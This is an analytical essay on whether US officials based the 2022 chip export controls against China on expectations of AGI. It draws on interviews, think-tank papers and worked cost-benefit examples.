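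The chip controls only partly meet these tests. They are useful in several of the worlds, and a government can lift them quickly, as the Trump administration showed with the H200. But lifting them does not undo China's responses, such as investing in its own chip industry. The authors also concede that controls might do harm in a world where AI is easy to copy and both countries are competing for foreign customers.

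Sullivan did not commit to any one scenario when he discussed the essay on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026) on 9 February. The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, introduced one of its eight scenarios, a race to a superintelligence that is hard to copy, as perhaps the most likely. Sullivan explained that this scenario assumes a world in which "we are just a short time away" from superintelligence, and said that many people, including the heads of major American AI laboratories, believed they were living in that world. He called the opposite possibility, that rivals can quickly follow any advance, "totally credible," and noted that the American laboratories were already complaining about Chinese companies that trained models to imitate theirs.

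### What he was sure of in 2022

Sullivan described his team's earlier beliefs more firmly in March 2026, when Bob Davis interviewed him for The Wire China. Asked about his September 2022 remark on keeping "as large a lead as possible," Sullivan said that before ChatGPT his team "had conviction" about AI's importance and the value of compute. He used the weaker word "possibility" for AGI. The two statements are consistent if he was confident in 2022 that AI would matter enormously but unsure how far or how fast it would go.

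The remark also helps explain the controls. Sullivan said the theory was not to "just go one generation behind" in the chips the United States was willing to sell. Suppose each generation of chips does three times as much work as the one before. A rival that can buy nothing newer than the previous generation needs three times as many chips to match an American laboratory, which a rich state could probably afford. If it can buy only chips from three generations back, it needs 27 times as many, plus the buildings and electricity to run them.

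He was less certain about the results. He told Davis that the controls had given the United States a huge advantage in compute, but that whether this would become a lasting advantage in AI was "yet to be fully written." At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, he put the American lead at the frontier at about six months and warned against sacrificing safety to preserve it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how close either country is to AGI, and how much the lead matters depends on which of his eight worlds turns out to be real.

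### Acting without a forecast

A government often has good reason to prepare for events it does not expect. Sullivan described one such case to ChinaTalk. In the autumn of 2022, when the administration was also issuing the first chip controls, senior intelligence officials told Biden that if Russia's lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically, there was a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons. If the chance of such a collapse was, say, one in five, the overall risk was 10 percent. The White House rehearsed its responses, warned Moscow and asked Beijing to intervene, while continuing to arm Ukraine. The precautions were not necessarily a mistake just because no nuclear attack followed.

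In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) make a similar case for planning ahead. They begin with events that overtook presidents' plans: the September 11 attacks for George W. Bush, the Arab revolutions for Barack Obama and the invasion of Ukraine for Biden. Their title goes further than Sullivan, who would plan mainly for the most likely scenario and insure against the worst ones.

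An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning could apply to chips. Suppose a government thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years. Restricting chip exports would cost the country $40 billion in lost sales, enforcement and retaliation. If AGI does arrive in that time and a rival gets it at the same moment, the country will suffer $1 trillion in damage from cyberattacks, lost military advantage and hurried work on safety. The restriction would delay the rival and reduce that damage by 40 percent, or $400 billion. The expected saving is

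0.15 × $400 billion = $60 billion

which is $20 billion more than the restriction costs. The government should therefore impose it, even though it thinks AGI will probably not arrive in time. In 85 cases out of 100 it will spend $40 billion and see no AGI within the five years.

The restriction is worth its cost if the chance of AGI is above the cost divided by the damage it would prevent, or $40 billion / $400 billion = 10 percent. An official who puts the chance at 8 percent should oppose the restriction, while officials who put it at 15 percent and 60 percent should both support it. An official's support therefore shows only that he put the chance above 10 percent. The most he was willing to pay would show more, since the official at 15 percent should accept a cost of up to $60 billion and the one at 60 percent a cost of up to $240 billion.

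The argument also depends on the other numbers. If rivals can copy advances easily, the restriction might reduce the damage by only 20 percent. The expected saving then falls to $30 billion and the restriction is no longer worth its cost, although the chance of AGI has not changed. Two officials who expect AGI at the same time can disagree about chip controls if they differ on how hard it is for rivals to catch up.

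Unlikely costs count as well as unlikely benefits. Labenz reminded Sullivan that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after the United States cut off its oil, and asked whether China might see the loss of advanced chips similarly. If the restriction in the example added a 1 percent risk of a war costing $5 trillion, the expected cost would rise by $50 billion and outweigh the benefit. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had seen no sign that Beijing felt it had to go to war over chips, partly because it believed it could make its own. He also saw a tension in the objection, since the people who raise it tend to say that the controls do not work. Labenz, however, thought the controls would work for a few years, but doubted that they would still matter if AGI had not arrived by 2030.

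A larger problem is that a bad enough outcome can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. If the damage were $1,000 trillion, a one in a thousand chance of it would carry an expected loss of $1 trillion. Sullivan partly avoids this problem by setting the existential questions aside and arguing from nearer, more limited harms. But he gave Labenz no percentage for AGI, and without one nobody can check whether AGI was likely enough to justify a particular measure. His own complaint about strategists who don't work out how confident they are applies here too.

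He has less need to estimate the chance of AGI if the controls are useful without it. In his account, they also deny China better weapons and better intelligence. Suppose those benefits are worth $25 billion in the example. The possibility of AGI then has to justify only the remaining $15 billion of the cost, and the restriction breaks even if the chance of AGI is just under 4 percent. If the benefits are worth $45 billion, the restriction is justified even if that chance is zero.

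## The view that the controls made sense without AGI

In late 2025 Ben Buchanan argued that the chip export controls were good policy whether or not anyone expected AGI. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, had suggested that the CHIPS Act was not an AGI policy from the start. Buchanan agreed, calling it a supply chain policy that a person could support without believing even in very powerful AI. He added that the export controls also "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies."

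His reason was that advanced chips have other dangerous uses. He said officials justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling," roughly code-breaking, which matter even apart from very powerful AI. He called that justification "completely true" and the policy long overdue.

Both uses are older than modern AI. A country that no longer sets off test explosions has to study its warheads by simulation. Programmers divide a model of the weapon into millions of small cells, calculate the pressure, temperature and movement of particles in each cell over a tiny time step, and repeat until the simulated explosion ends. With more computing power, they can use smaller cells and try more designs. Code-breakers use computing power to test possible keys and look for weaknesses in a cipher.

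### Justification and motive

This is compatible with what Buchanan said in the Klein interview of March 2025, when he forecast something close to AGI within Trump's term and said the controls had bought time to prepare. In the later interview he was explaining which assumptions a defender of the controls needs, not retracting his forecast.

Buchanan's remark about AGI concerns whether the policy was wise and leaves open what motivated the people who wrote it. Similarly, if a woman insulates her roof expecting the price of heating gas to triple, and the insulation would pay for itself at today's price, she can truthfully say that it makes sense without her forecast, even if the forecast was the reason she did it.

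The rest of the interview suggests that AI was what motivated Buchanan. He said he was proud that the government had taken some of its biggest actions "before the whole world woke up," which fits AI better than nuclear simulation, a use specialists had known about for decades. He also claimed that the controls were robustly good "given the importance of computing power," and said he had come to believe in that importance by watching AI improve. So his case for the controls didn't depend on AGI, but it still relied on AI. He later said he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, or to give up preeminence in AI.

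Buchanan also recalled that Jason Matheny, who oversaw technology policy at the White House early in the administration, asked how many other opportunities like the chip controls existed and whether officials could find ten more. Buchanan said they eventually did something similar with biology equipment, but he knew of nothing else with as much leverage. Matheny's question fits a broader search for technologies that a rival needs and the United States can withhold. Someone who saw the controls purely as a response to AGI would have had little reason to ask it.

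### The scale of nuclear modeling

Tarun Chhabra gave less weight to the nuclear argument when he spoke to the same host on 4 September 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that the development of language models, and views about where it was going, had been "a big focus" when the controls were introduced. But he said people at the time could most easily understand that the chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. He said this was true, but "not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls."

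Schneider offered an order-of-magnitude guess that between half a percent and 2 percent of the chips probably go directly to nuclear modeling or similar uses. He attributed the figure to Chhabra, who gave no number in the published conversation, and neither man cited a source.

Scale matters, as a rough example shows. Suppose China would buy a million advanced chips a year if it could, and its weapons laboratories would use 1 percent of them, or 10,000. Suppose also that the controls cut the supply by 90 percent. China still gets 100,000 chips through smuggling, loopholes and its own factories, and its government can give the laboratories their 10,000 first, so nuclear modeling continues as before. The companies that wanted the other 990,000 chips, mostly to train and run AI models, have to share the remaining 90,000. The controls would have to cut the supply by more than 99 percent to take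 even one chip from the laboratories.

In The Wire China's 2026 interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, accepted that Chinese buyers can get restricted chips on black and gray markets, but doubted that they can get as many as they need. This is a good argument for controls aimed at large AI models, which require tens of thousands of chips, but a poor one for controls aimed at a weapons laboratory, which might need no more than smugglers can supply.

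Buchanan could answer that the harm a chip can do depends on its use. A few chips used to improve a warhead might matter more than a much larger number used to recommend videos. A government may also reasonably refuse to supply a rival's nuclear program even if the rival can get the chips elsewhere. But if nuclear work were the whole concern, Washington could have restricted sales only to the nuclear laboratories and their suppliers. Estevez described the move from controls on particular organizations to controls on a whole country as one of the Biden administration's main additions to Trump's first-term policy.

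Restricting the whole country makes more sense if, as Chhabra believes, any chip sold to a Chinese company may end up serving the state. He said Chinese technology companies stopped resisting demands from the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view, and that it has since been safe to assume the military and intelligence services will use whatever commercial technology helps them. He accepted that controls on such technology also hurt ordinary business. The argument does not depend on AGI, and it covers far more than nuclear weapons. He gave the example of a Chinese cloud company that already sells computing and cybersecurity to the security services and will naturally sell them AI as well.

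The two men agree that the nuclear uses were real and that AI was important to the people who designed the policy. But Buchanan thinks the public case was enough, while Chhabra treats it as true but secondary, a way of explaining the controls to people who did not yet see where language models were heading. Chhabra's account explains more about the policy, because nuclear modeling alone would not lead a government to restrict the entire Chinese market for AI chips. Neither man said that the controls depended on AGI arriving by a particular date.

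### Chhabra's forecast in 2025 and his memory of 2022

Chhabra had a short timeline by September 2025, when he was working for Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk that "we still think you'll see transformative capabilities over the next three years," or by about September 2028. He said everyone should apply a healthy discount to that forecast. But he thought that if the chance was better than even, or 60 or 70 percent, the United States should prepare for such capabilities and try not to let the race with China become close.

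Schneider then asked how much a small chance (a few percent to the low teens) of radical, science-fiction futures had influenced policymaking. Chhabra replied with examples from 2025: Anthropic's engineers were using its coding model for about 90 percent of their tasks, and a demonstration suggested that an attacker could repeat the Equifax breach, a huge data theft from a credit-reporting company, with less than fifty cents' worth of AI use. He didn't accept Schneider's odds or give his own for 2022, so the exchange contains no forecast from the time of the controls.

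He gave one hint about timing when he recalled 2022, saying that the perpetual problem was getting people to think "a year or two ahead" on an exponential curve. This suggests that he expected language models to improve noticeably within that time and found others slow to see it, but neither belief is a forecast of AGI. Chhabra also said that many people would have been skeptical if he had told them three years earlier what coding models could do by 2025, though he did not claim to have predicted it.

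Chhabra explained Sullivan's phrase about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" by the kind of rival the United States faces. He said that during the Cold War, the United States and its allies, which coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, did not aim to sell the Soviet Union technology two generations behind the best. That practice became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States no longer had a major enemy preparing to fight it. Chhabra believes China is now such an enemy, so the reason for selling it slightly older technology is gone.

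Chhabra took expectations of AI into account when he discussed how much harm to ordinary trade a government should tolerate. He said that if officials think a technology could be transformative, they should take more risk to keep it from a rival. By this reasoning, the rivalry already justified some controls, and the expected power of AI was a reason to make them stricter.

### McGuire and the staff's doubts about scaling

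Chris McGuire, a civil servant who spent almost three years on the NSC staff and became its deputy senior director for technology, has said the most about how confident his colleagues were. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026; AI-generated transcript), he said that some people in the administration were completely convinced the scaling laws would hold, while others, including him, thought this was a strong possibility but far from guaranteed. He said they all expected the controls to be worthwhile "no matter what."

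He explained only part of that claim. If AI chips matter a great deal, he said, the controls are obviously a good policy. But if the scaling laws had failed in 2023 and larger models had stopped getting better, China would have lost little by going without the chips, while American companies would still have lost sales and Beijing would still have had a grievance. Limiting the military uses Buchanan mentioned might have outweighed those drawbacks, though Chhabra's point about scale is a reason not to rely on that. McGuire's claim is easier to accept if it means that the probable gains were much larger than the drawbacks, not that the controls would have made sense in every possible future.

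The host, Sebastian Mallaby, put the short-timeline argument to him. Two or three years earlier, the head of a major AI laboratory had told Mallaby that it would not matter if the controls eventually leaked. They only had to slow China for three or four years, the lab head said, because by then AI would be improving itself so quickly that the country in front would have won.

McGuire replied that he and his colleagues had not tied the policy to an "intelligence explosion" of this kind. They thought very powerful models would become increasingly important, "AGI or not," and that the United States should have an enduring policy of keeping as large a lead as possible. He acknowledged that some people reasoned the way the laboratory head had, but did not say whether any of them were in government.

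This is the most direct denial any of the officials has given, although he had high expectations for AI. He recalled a theory in 2021 and 2022 that AI would get "really good really fast." He thought a model that could think as well as people, even if only at niche tasks, would be extraordinarily valuable because it could plan military logistics, advise commanders and give its owner the advantage in cyber operations. "Really fast" comes close to a short timeline, but he gave no year, and the benefits he listed do not require AGI.

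McGuire also said the controls were always supposed to hurt more over time, comparing this to boiling a frog. Each new generation of models would need many more chips than the last, so a shortage that China could work around at first would become harder to bear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, interviewed former officials for a history of Biden's China strategy and found that the NSC's technology staff had reasoned the same way. They assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so that small actions near "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later.

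An example with invented growth rates shows how this works. Suppose American and Chinese developers begin with equal compute. The American total then quadruples every year, while the controls hold China's growth to a tripling. After n years, China's share of the American total is

(3/4)^n

which is 75 percent after one year, 56 percent after two and 24 percent after five. The gap opens slowly and then becomes very large.

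On these numbers, an official who expected AGI within two years would have gained much less from the policy than one who expected the most important systems in five or ten. The second official would still have been in a hurry, because every year of delay postpones the whole sequence. So the urgency that Carnegie describes among the staff is weak evidence that they thought AGI was close.

### Estevez, Raimondo and the argument with the Treasury

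Estevez gave two accounts of what the controls were for. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group. According to CSIS's transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he said the controls on chips and chip-making equipment had "all been about" impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. He listed military uses such as targeting and autonomous warfare. He also expected the next generations of models, though not those already in use, to help with cyberattacks and with developing biological agents.

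His account supports Chhabra's memory that language models were a main target. But Estevez was describing four sets of rules together, the latest a day old, and his concern about future models may relate more to the later rules. He also joined the bureau only in April 2022, by which time, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC's technology staff had won senior approval for their approach and the administration had an initial plan for the controls.

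In the 2026 interview with The Wire China, he described the aim more narrowly, as slowing China's development of military AI. A former Pentagon official, he said American forces should never go into a fair fight, and he compared having the best chips to having better radar. On that view, AI is a very important military technology, as many others have been before it. He expected the controls to become less effective as China caught up, and thought they should last until China could make comparable chips itself.

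Estevez was also asked, on both occasions, about Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary he served under, who had said in late 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand." He told the CSIS audience that she meant investment at home was critical, not that the controls were worthless. Her remark was about how long controls can work and doesn't imply a timeline for AGI. Estevez valued a temporary delay because it gave American companies time to move ahead.

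Raimondo later warned, in McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, that if AI keeps advancing at its current rate and nobody helps workers through the transition, unemployment will reach 10 to 15 percent and political violence will follow. Her warning was about jobs and doesn't show what she expected in 2022. According to Carnegie, at the time of the controls she leaned toward the Treasury Department's more liberal position on exports.

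Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology for longer, partly because that dependence would be useful in later negotiations over AI. Biden's security advisers answered that China's leader, Xi Jinping, was already trying to replace American technology, and that selling chips in the meantime would help Chinese military and cyber organizations build AI models sooner. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the two sides disagreed about whether the controls would work and whether dependence was worth preserving. Biden sided with his security advisers because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

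Carnegie's account also gives a mundane explanation for the date of the first controls. The initial plan was ready by late 2021, but the agencies then spent most of a year disagreeing over how far to go. In August 2022 China responded angrily to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives. One official said China's response "enabled us to pull the trigger" in October. Some staff may have watched AI's progress anxiously throughout, but the timing depended a good deal on other things.

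### Accounts that put AGI at the center

According to one passage in Carnegie's history, Biden officials believed that restrictions on technology would be an essential tool for winning "the race to artificial general intelligence." This conflicts with McGuire's denial and comes closer than any other account by or about the officials to naming AGI as a purpose of the controls.

The passage paraphrases "Biden officials" as a group. It does not separate their views in 2021 from their views by 2024, or indicate when they expected the race to end. If the wording is the officials' own, it shows that some of them had AGI in mind as the eventual prize, which is more than Buchanan, Chhabra or McGuire said about 2022 in their interviews, but it does not show that they expected AGI soon.

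Some outside writers make a similar claim. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that policy formed around the fear that China would misuse AI and gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first, and that the October 2022 controls were a result. The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, gives a more limited explanation. He thinks "the real cause" of the 2022 controls was the NSC's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, along with its concern about scaling laws. His explanation agrees with Chhabra and McGuire's and doesn't require anyone at the White House to have believed in AGI.

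Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* uses Miller's explanation in an argument against strict controls. The article suggests that the Biden administration may have had in mind one of the worlds in Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, where China is racing for a superintelligence that is hard to copy. It argues that if that world is not close, selling China better chips may be reasonable. Buchanan and McGuire would reply that a lead in ordinary, imperfect AI is already worth protecting. They disagree with Brookings mainly about how much military advantage AI can give a country before it gets close to superintelligence, and how much trade is worth giving up for that advantage.

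## What the officials believed before October 2022

Several of the officials published their views on chips before they joined the government, so readers can compare their memories of 2021 with what they wrote at the time. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of the group had written about the idea in 2019 and 2020, and that "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted. The writings support his account on compute, but none of these officials based the case for controls on AGI. On finished chips, they recommended a milder policy than the one the government adopted.

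### The papers from Georgetown

Most of these writings came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University whose founding director was Jason Matheny. Buchanan worked there, as did Saif Khan, who joined the NSC staff in April 2021. Chhabra and four co-authors wrote a February 2020 CSET paper on working with allies to shape the course of AI.

In December 2019, Khan argued in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that specialized chips were critical to leading AI research. Training a system like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could cost tens of millions of dollars with such chips and orders of magnitude more without them. He identified photolithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto silicon, as the step in chip production where China depended most on other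 countries. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Its only competitor in the next-best kind was Japan's Nikon.

Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing by a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Khan estimated that without advanced foreign tools, China's factories would eventually make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips, while leading AI chips were usually made at 16 nanometers or below. He also listed drawbacks of cutting China off. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, earned 30 percent of its revenue there. Companies might move abroad to escape the rules, as satellite makers had done, and China might retaliate.

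In CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, Khan and Alexander Mann explained why a government would restrict chips in particular. General-purpose AI software, data and algorithms make poor targets for export controls, which leaves the hardware. They thought it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier without state-of-the-art AI chips, and calculated that using a chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor equaled 26 years of normal progress in processors.

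Buchanan made the argument for a wider audience that summer in a Foreign Affairs article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He thought American policymakers paid too much attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, and too little to compute, where the United States and its allies had the advantage. China still imported 84 percent of its chips, and he argued that export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment could slow Chinese AI and keep China reliant on foreign suppliers.

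He was cautious about which controls to use. He wrote that both kinds might bring diminishing returns because shutting out Western competitors could help China build its own industry. Restricting equipment "may therefore be the most promising approach," since China was less likely to develop that technology alone. The maximalist view he later described to ChinaTalk may have been his position inside the White House, but the 2020 article is more tentative.

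The forecasts in these papers are about China's chip industry. Khan expected China to remain reliant on foreign equipment for at least another decade, and Buchanan cited a Chinese goal of meeting 80 percent of the country's demand for chips by 2030. Buchanan also warned that policymakers' window to act was "likely closing." He wrote this just after discussing how China might learn to make its own chips and equipment, so he probably meant that the window would close once China no longer depended on foreign suppliers. An official could find that urgent without having any view on when AGI would arrive.

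### Equipment first, then chips

Shortly before the administration took office, Khan (2021) argued in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the United States and its allies should refuse nearly all licenses to sell China advanced chip-making equipment, along with certain materials and software. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, and its suppliers could decide how it used them. Khan recommended that the United States and its allies block chip sales to the Chinese military, supercomputing centers and companies close to the state, and prevent uses such as military AI, code-breaking, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance, but "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses."

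Khan's plan named nuclear weapons and cryptology almost two years before the rules, in a list that also included AI. Buchanan said in 2025 that nuclear weapons and cryptology justified the controls. The earlier list gives a skeptic less reason to suspect that the government chose those examples to avoid talking about AI.

Khan's recommendation also differs from the October 2022 controls on the point most relevant to AGI timelines. He and Buchanan both emphasized restricting equipment, which takes effect more slowly than restricting chips and suits someone who expects a long competition. If Khan had expected AGI by 2025 and feared that China would get it first, he would have had little reason to recommend selling AI chips to Chinese technology companies in the meantime. He may have thought a broader ban was politically impossible, or that it would anger allies whose help he needed on equipment.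 Even so, his recommendation is better evidence of what he expected than the absence of the term AGI, which a cautious author might have avoided.

By October 2022 the government had decided to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to all of China, including to commercial buyers. Officials may have come to think that AI was advancing faster than they had assumed. They may also have concluded that Khan's distinction between buyers would not work in practice. A cloud company can use the same chips to recommend products and to analyze satellite images for the army, and an American licensing officer cannot see the change. Chhabra's later remarks about Chinese companies and the security services fit this second explanation, which does not involve AI timelines.

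McGuire described how the officials took this step, but not what convinced them. The legal tool was already available, because the Trump administration had used it in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made at TSMC, on the ground that TSMC's factories use American technology. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that Biden's staff "took that logic and then expanded it," applying it to a whole country instead of one company, and to certain types of chips instead of all chips.

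### What the scaling results and GPT-3 showed

Buchanan's technical evidence came from two pieces of work in 2020. The first was the scaling-laws paper by Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others, most of them then at OpenAI. They trained many language models, varying the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute, and measured how well each model predicted the next word. The error fell along smooth curves as these quantities increased, and some of the curves held over a more than ten-million-fold increase. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05, the value used in the first section's illustration. They expected the curves to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly, and they left open how much performance on useful tasks would improve as prediction improved.

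OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word, but it could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar, unscramble anagrams and translate. Buchanan noted in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* that readers judged some of its writing convincingly human 88 percent of the time. The model had gained this range of skills largely because OpenAI spent more on compute, which was strong support for anyone who already suspected that compute was decisive.

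Buchanan did not present it as a step toward AGI. In the same paper, he warned that policymakers who failed to understand AI would miss "what the technology cannot yet do, despite its hype," and he listed AI's lack of transparency and potential for bias as current flaws. The military uses he named were logistics, intelligence analysis, autonomous weapons, drones and cyberattacks.

The results could not have given him a date in any case. According to the figures in Majalla's text of his article, training GPT-3 took 3,640 quadrillion calculations a second for a day, or

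3.64 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

The AI Diffusion Framework's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 320 times the number used to train GPT-3. If error falls with training compute at an exponent of 0.05, a model trained at that threshold should have an error about 25 percent lower than GPT-3's. An official in 2020 could have calculated that drop, but would not have known whether it meant a model that wrote slightly better paragraphs or one that could do a lawyer's job.

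He would also have had to guess when anyone would pay for such a model. Buchanan reported that the compute used for the largest AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, the doubling of a chip's power every two years, accounts for only an eightfold increase over those six years. The remaining factor of about 37,500 came from using more chips, running them for longer and designing them specially for AI. Khan and Mann put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million. If compute had grown at the same rate for another six years, and developers had achieved the extra factor of 37,500 only by paying for more chips and longer runs, a single training run would have cost up to $3.75 trillion. Better chip designs would have made it much less expensive, but growth clearly had to slow at some point, and no one could tell from the scaling laws when.

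### What they may have left out

The authors may have thought more about AGI than they wrote. In 2020 many people in Washington would have regarded it as science fiction, and a researcher trying to persuade them to restrict chip sales had good reason to talk about drones and code-breaking instead. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the dangers of very advanced AI, had funded much of CSET's launch. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI attracted him around 2015 because it was "conceptually driving toward something bigger" than cyber operations and raised questions about intelligence and humanity, though he admitted he had not known exactly where it was heading.

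So the papers cannot rule out that some of the group privately expected AGI fairly soon. They do show that the conviction about compute was genuine and came before the controls, which is the officials' main claim. Buchanan made a version of this claim while still in office, saying in December 2024 that the administration had been "thinking about this before ChatGPT," according to a transcript from The Cipher Brief (2024). His examples were the chip controls and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 2022 White House paper about protecting the public from unfair or unsafe automated systems. Neither example shows what he then expected of AGI.

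### The argument inside the government

Once in the White House, the group found that acting on its theory was harder than having one. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that someone in one meeting answered him, "Well, that's great, Professor Buchanan, you've worked out the theory," and added that the people in the room were dealing with practice. He thought some of the resistance was fair. The government was proposing to cut an enormous country off from an important technology and to take sales from an American company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Sullivan told The Verge that Nvidia objected in 2022 because it would lose a lot of money.

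Buchanan credits Sullivan, the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and Biden himself with protecting the group's work, but he does not describe the argument that persuaded them. In other accounts, senior officials had fairly practical reasons, such as the common-sense one that the Carnegie Endowment attributes to Biden. McGuire adds that the United States could act. Five companies, three of them American, made most of the world's advanced chip-making equipment, and no maker of advanced chips could do without American technology. Neither reason requires a forecast of AGI, although a senior official who had one could have found both more pressing.

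Buchanan was surprised that he never heard the objection that the government lacked the staff to enforce the rules. He considers it the best argument against the policy, although he does not accept it. It should have especially worried anyone who expected AGI soon, since smuggling does the most damage if the critical systems arrive before the government can build up its enforcement.

The gaps in the controls also give some idea of how officials saw the danger. Khan's 2021 plan had included restrictions on Chinese access to cloud computing, which lets a customer rent chips in someone else's data center. The administration left that route open until shortly before its term ended. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a Chinese company could legally train its best model entirely on an American cloud. He now regards this as a serious loophole, but said there had once been an argument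 for it, because China would be using computers that the US government could switch off. That argument is easier to accept if dangerous systems are some way off and the government will have time to notice them. An official who feared that China might build AGI within two or three years would have found it much less convincing, particularly since customers can hide behind front companies.

The controls on chip-making equipment were also weaker than they might have been. The government could have used the foreign direct product rule to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling these tools to China, as it did with chips, and Buchanan would have preferred that. Instead it negotiated with the two countries, and Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that China's imports of such equipment roughly doubled after the controls began. Diplomacy delayed the measure that Buchanan and Khan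 had thought most promising in 2020 and 2021, while the ban on finished chips took effect quickly. Part of the reason for this difference was that Washington did not want to coerce its allies, though someone who looked only at how the policy worked in practice might conclude that officials were in a hurry to limit China's AI in the short run.

### The Situation Room exercise

The best evidence that senior officials were thinking about AGI in 2022 is Sullivan's account to the journalist Billy Perrigo for TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published on 27 August 2025. By his account, he started a planning process across several agencies in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do in a race for advanced AI. Sullivan said they played the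 two countries' moves "against each other to see how the race might unfold."

The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce's participation matters because that department wrote the chip rules. The details remain classified.

TIME describes AGI as the reason for the exercise, whereas The Verge describes a study of an AI arms race in which AGI was one of several scenarios, along with trade wars and real wars. Both descriptions are reporters' summaries, so it is hard to know how prominent AGI was in the exercise itself. The Verge's interviewer cited the TIME article when she brought up the exercise, so her date of 2022 may come from that article and should not count as separate confirmation.

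Neither outlet gives a month for the exercise, and an exercise held after 7 October could not have inspired the rules issued that day. About 76 percent of 2022 had passed by then, so without other evidence, the process probably began before the controls. But when The Verge asked whether the exercise had considered private companies getting their way over the government, Sullivan replied that the scenarios had presumed "continuity of the export control policy." This suggests that the controls already existed, or that officials had at least decided on them. If he would be three times as likely to say this about an exercise that began after the controls as about one that began before, the two possibilities are about equally likely. He may also have been recalling later sessions of a process that began earlier in the year, since TIME describes more than one meeting.

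The administration had an initial plan for the controls by late 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so an exercise in any month of 2022 could not have been the source of the idea. If it took place in the spring or summer, it could still have influenced how far the rules went, or helped Sullivan decide to approve them while the agencies were arguing.

Holding the exercise shows that Sullivan thought AGI was worth several departments' time in 2022, when few governments were discussing it. Like the White House's rehearsals for a Russian nuclear strike, it is little evidence of how likely he thought the event was or how soon he expected it. TIME reports that he grew more concerned during his time in office that AI could go catastrophically wrong, so the worry he expressed in 2025 was probably stronger than what he felt when he held the exercise in the Situation Room.

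## What the government said when it issued the controls

The Situation Room exercise was secret, and in public the administration made a much narrower case for restricting chips, in speeches, four sets of rules and a presidential memorandum between September 2022 and January 2025. The first rule described AI mostly as a tool for doing existing military work better. By January 2025, officials were writing about general-purpose models that might keep getting more powerful. They did not mention AGI when they announced any of the controls. Export-control law requires national security or foreign policy reasons, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody had AGI in mind.

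### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

Three weeks before the first controls, Sullivan told a conference on emerging technology that a few technologies would matter far more than the rest "over the coming decade" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He named three families: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. Computing included AI, microelectronics and quantum information systems. He said advances in computing hardware, algorithms and large datasets were producing discoveries in nearly every science, along with economic growth and military modernization.

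In his 2020 paper, Buchanan had described hardware, algorithms and data as the three ingredients of AI and called them the "AI triad", so some of the specialists' thinking may have influenced the speech. But Sullivan did not repeat their conclusion that compute mattered most, and he did not mention general-purpose AI, AGI or any level of ability that AI might reach.

The phrase that officials later quoted, "as large of a lead as possible," comes from a passage on export controls. Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and that this was no longer enough. He applied the new standard to "certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips," because they were foundational, meaning that many other technologies depend on them. An official who expected AGI soon would want the largest possible lead in chips, but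 so would one who was thinking about missiles, radar and drug discovery.

The ten-year horizon can also be read in more than one way. It would have been an odd choice for someone who thought the decisive event was three or four years away. But it fits a description of industrial policy, since factories take years to build and Sullivan spent much of the speech on the $52 billion that the CHIPS Act had just provided for semiconductor manufacturing and research.

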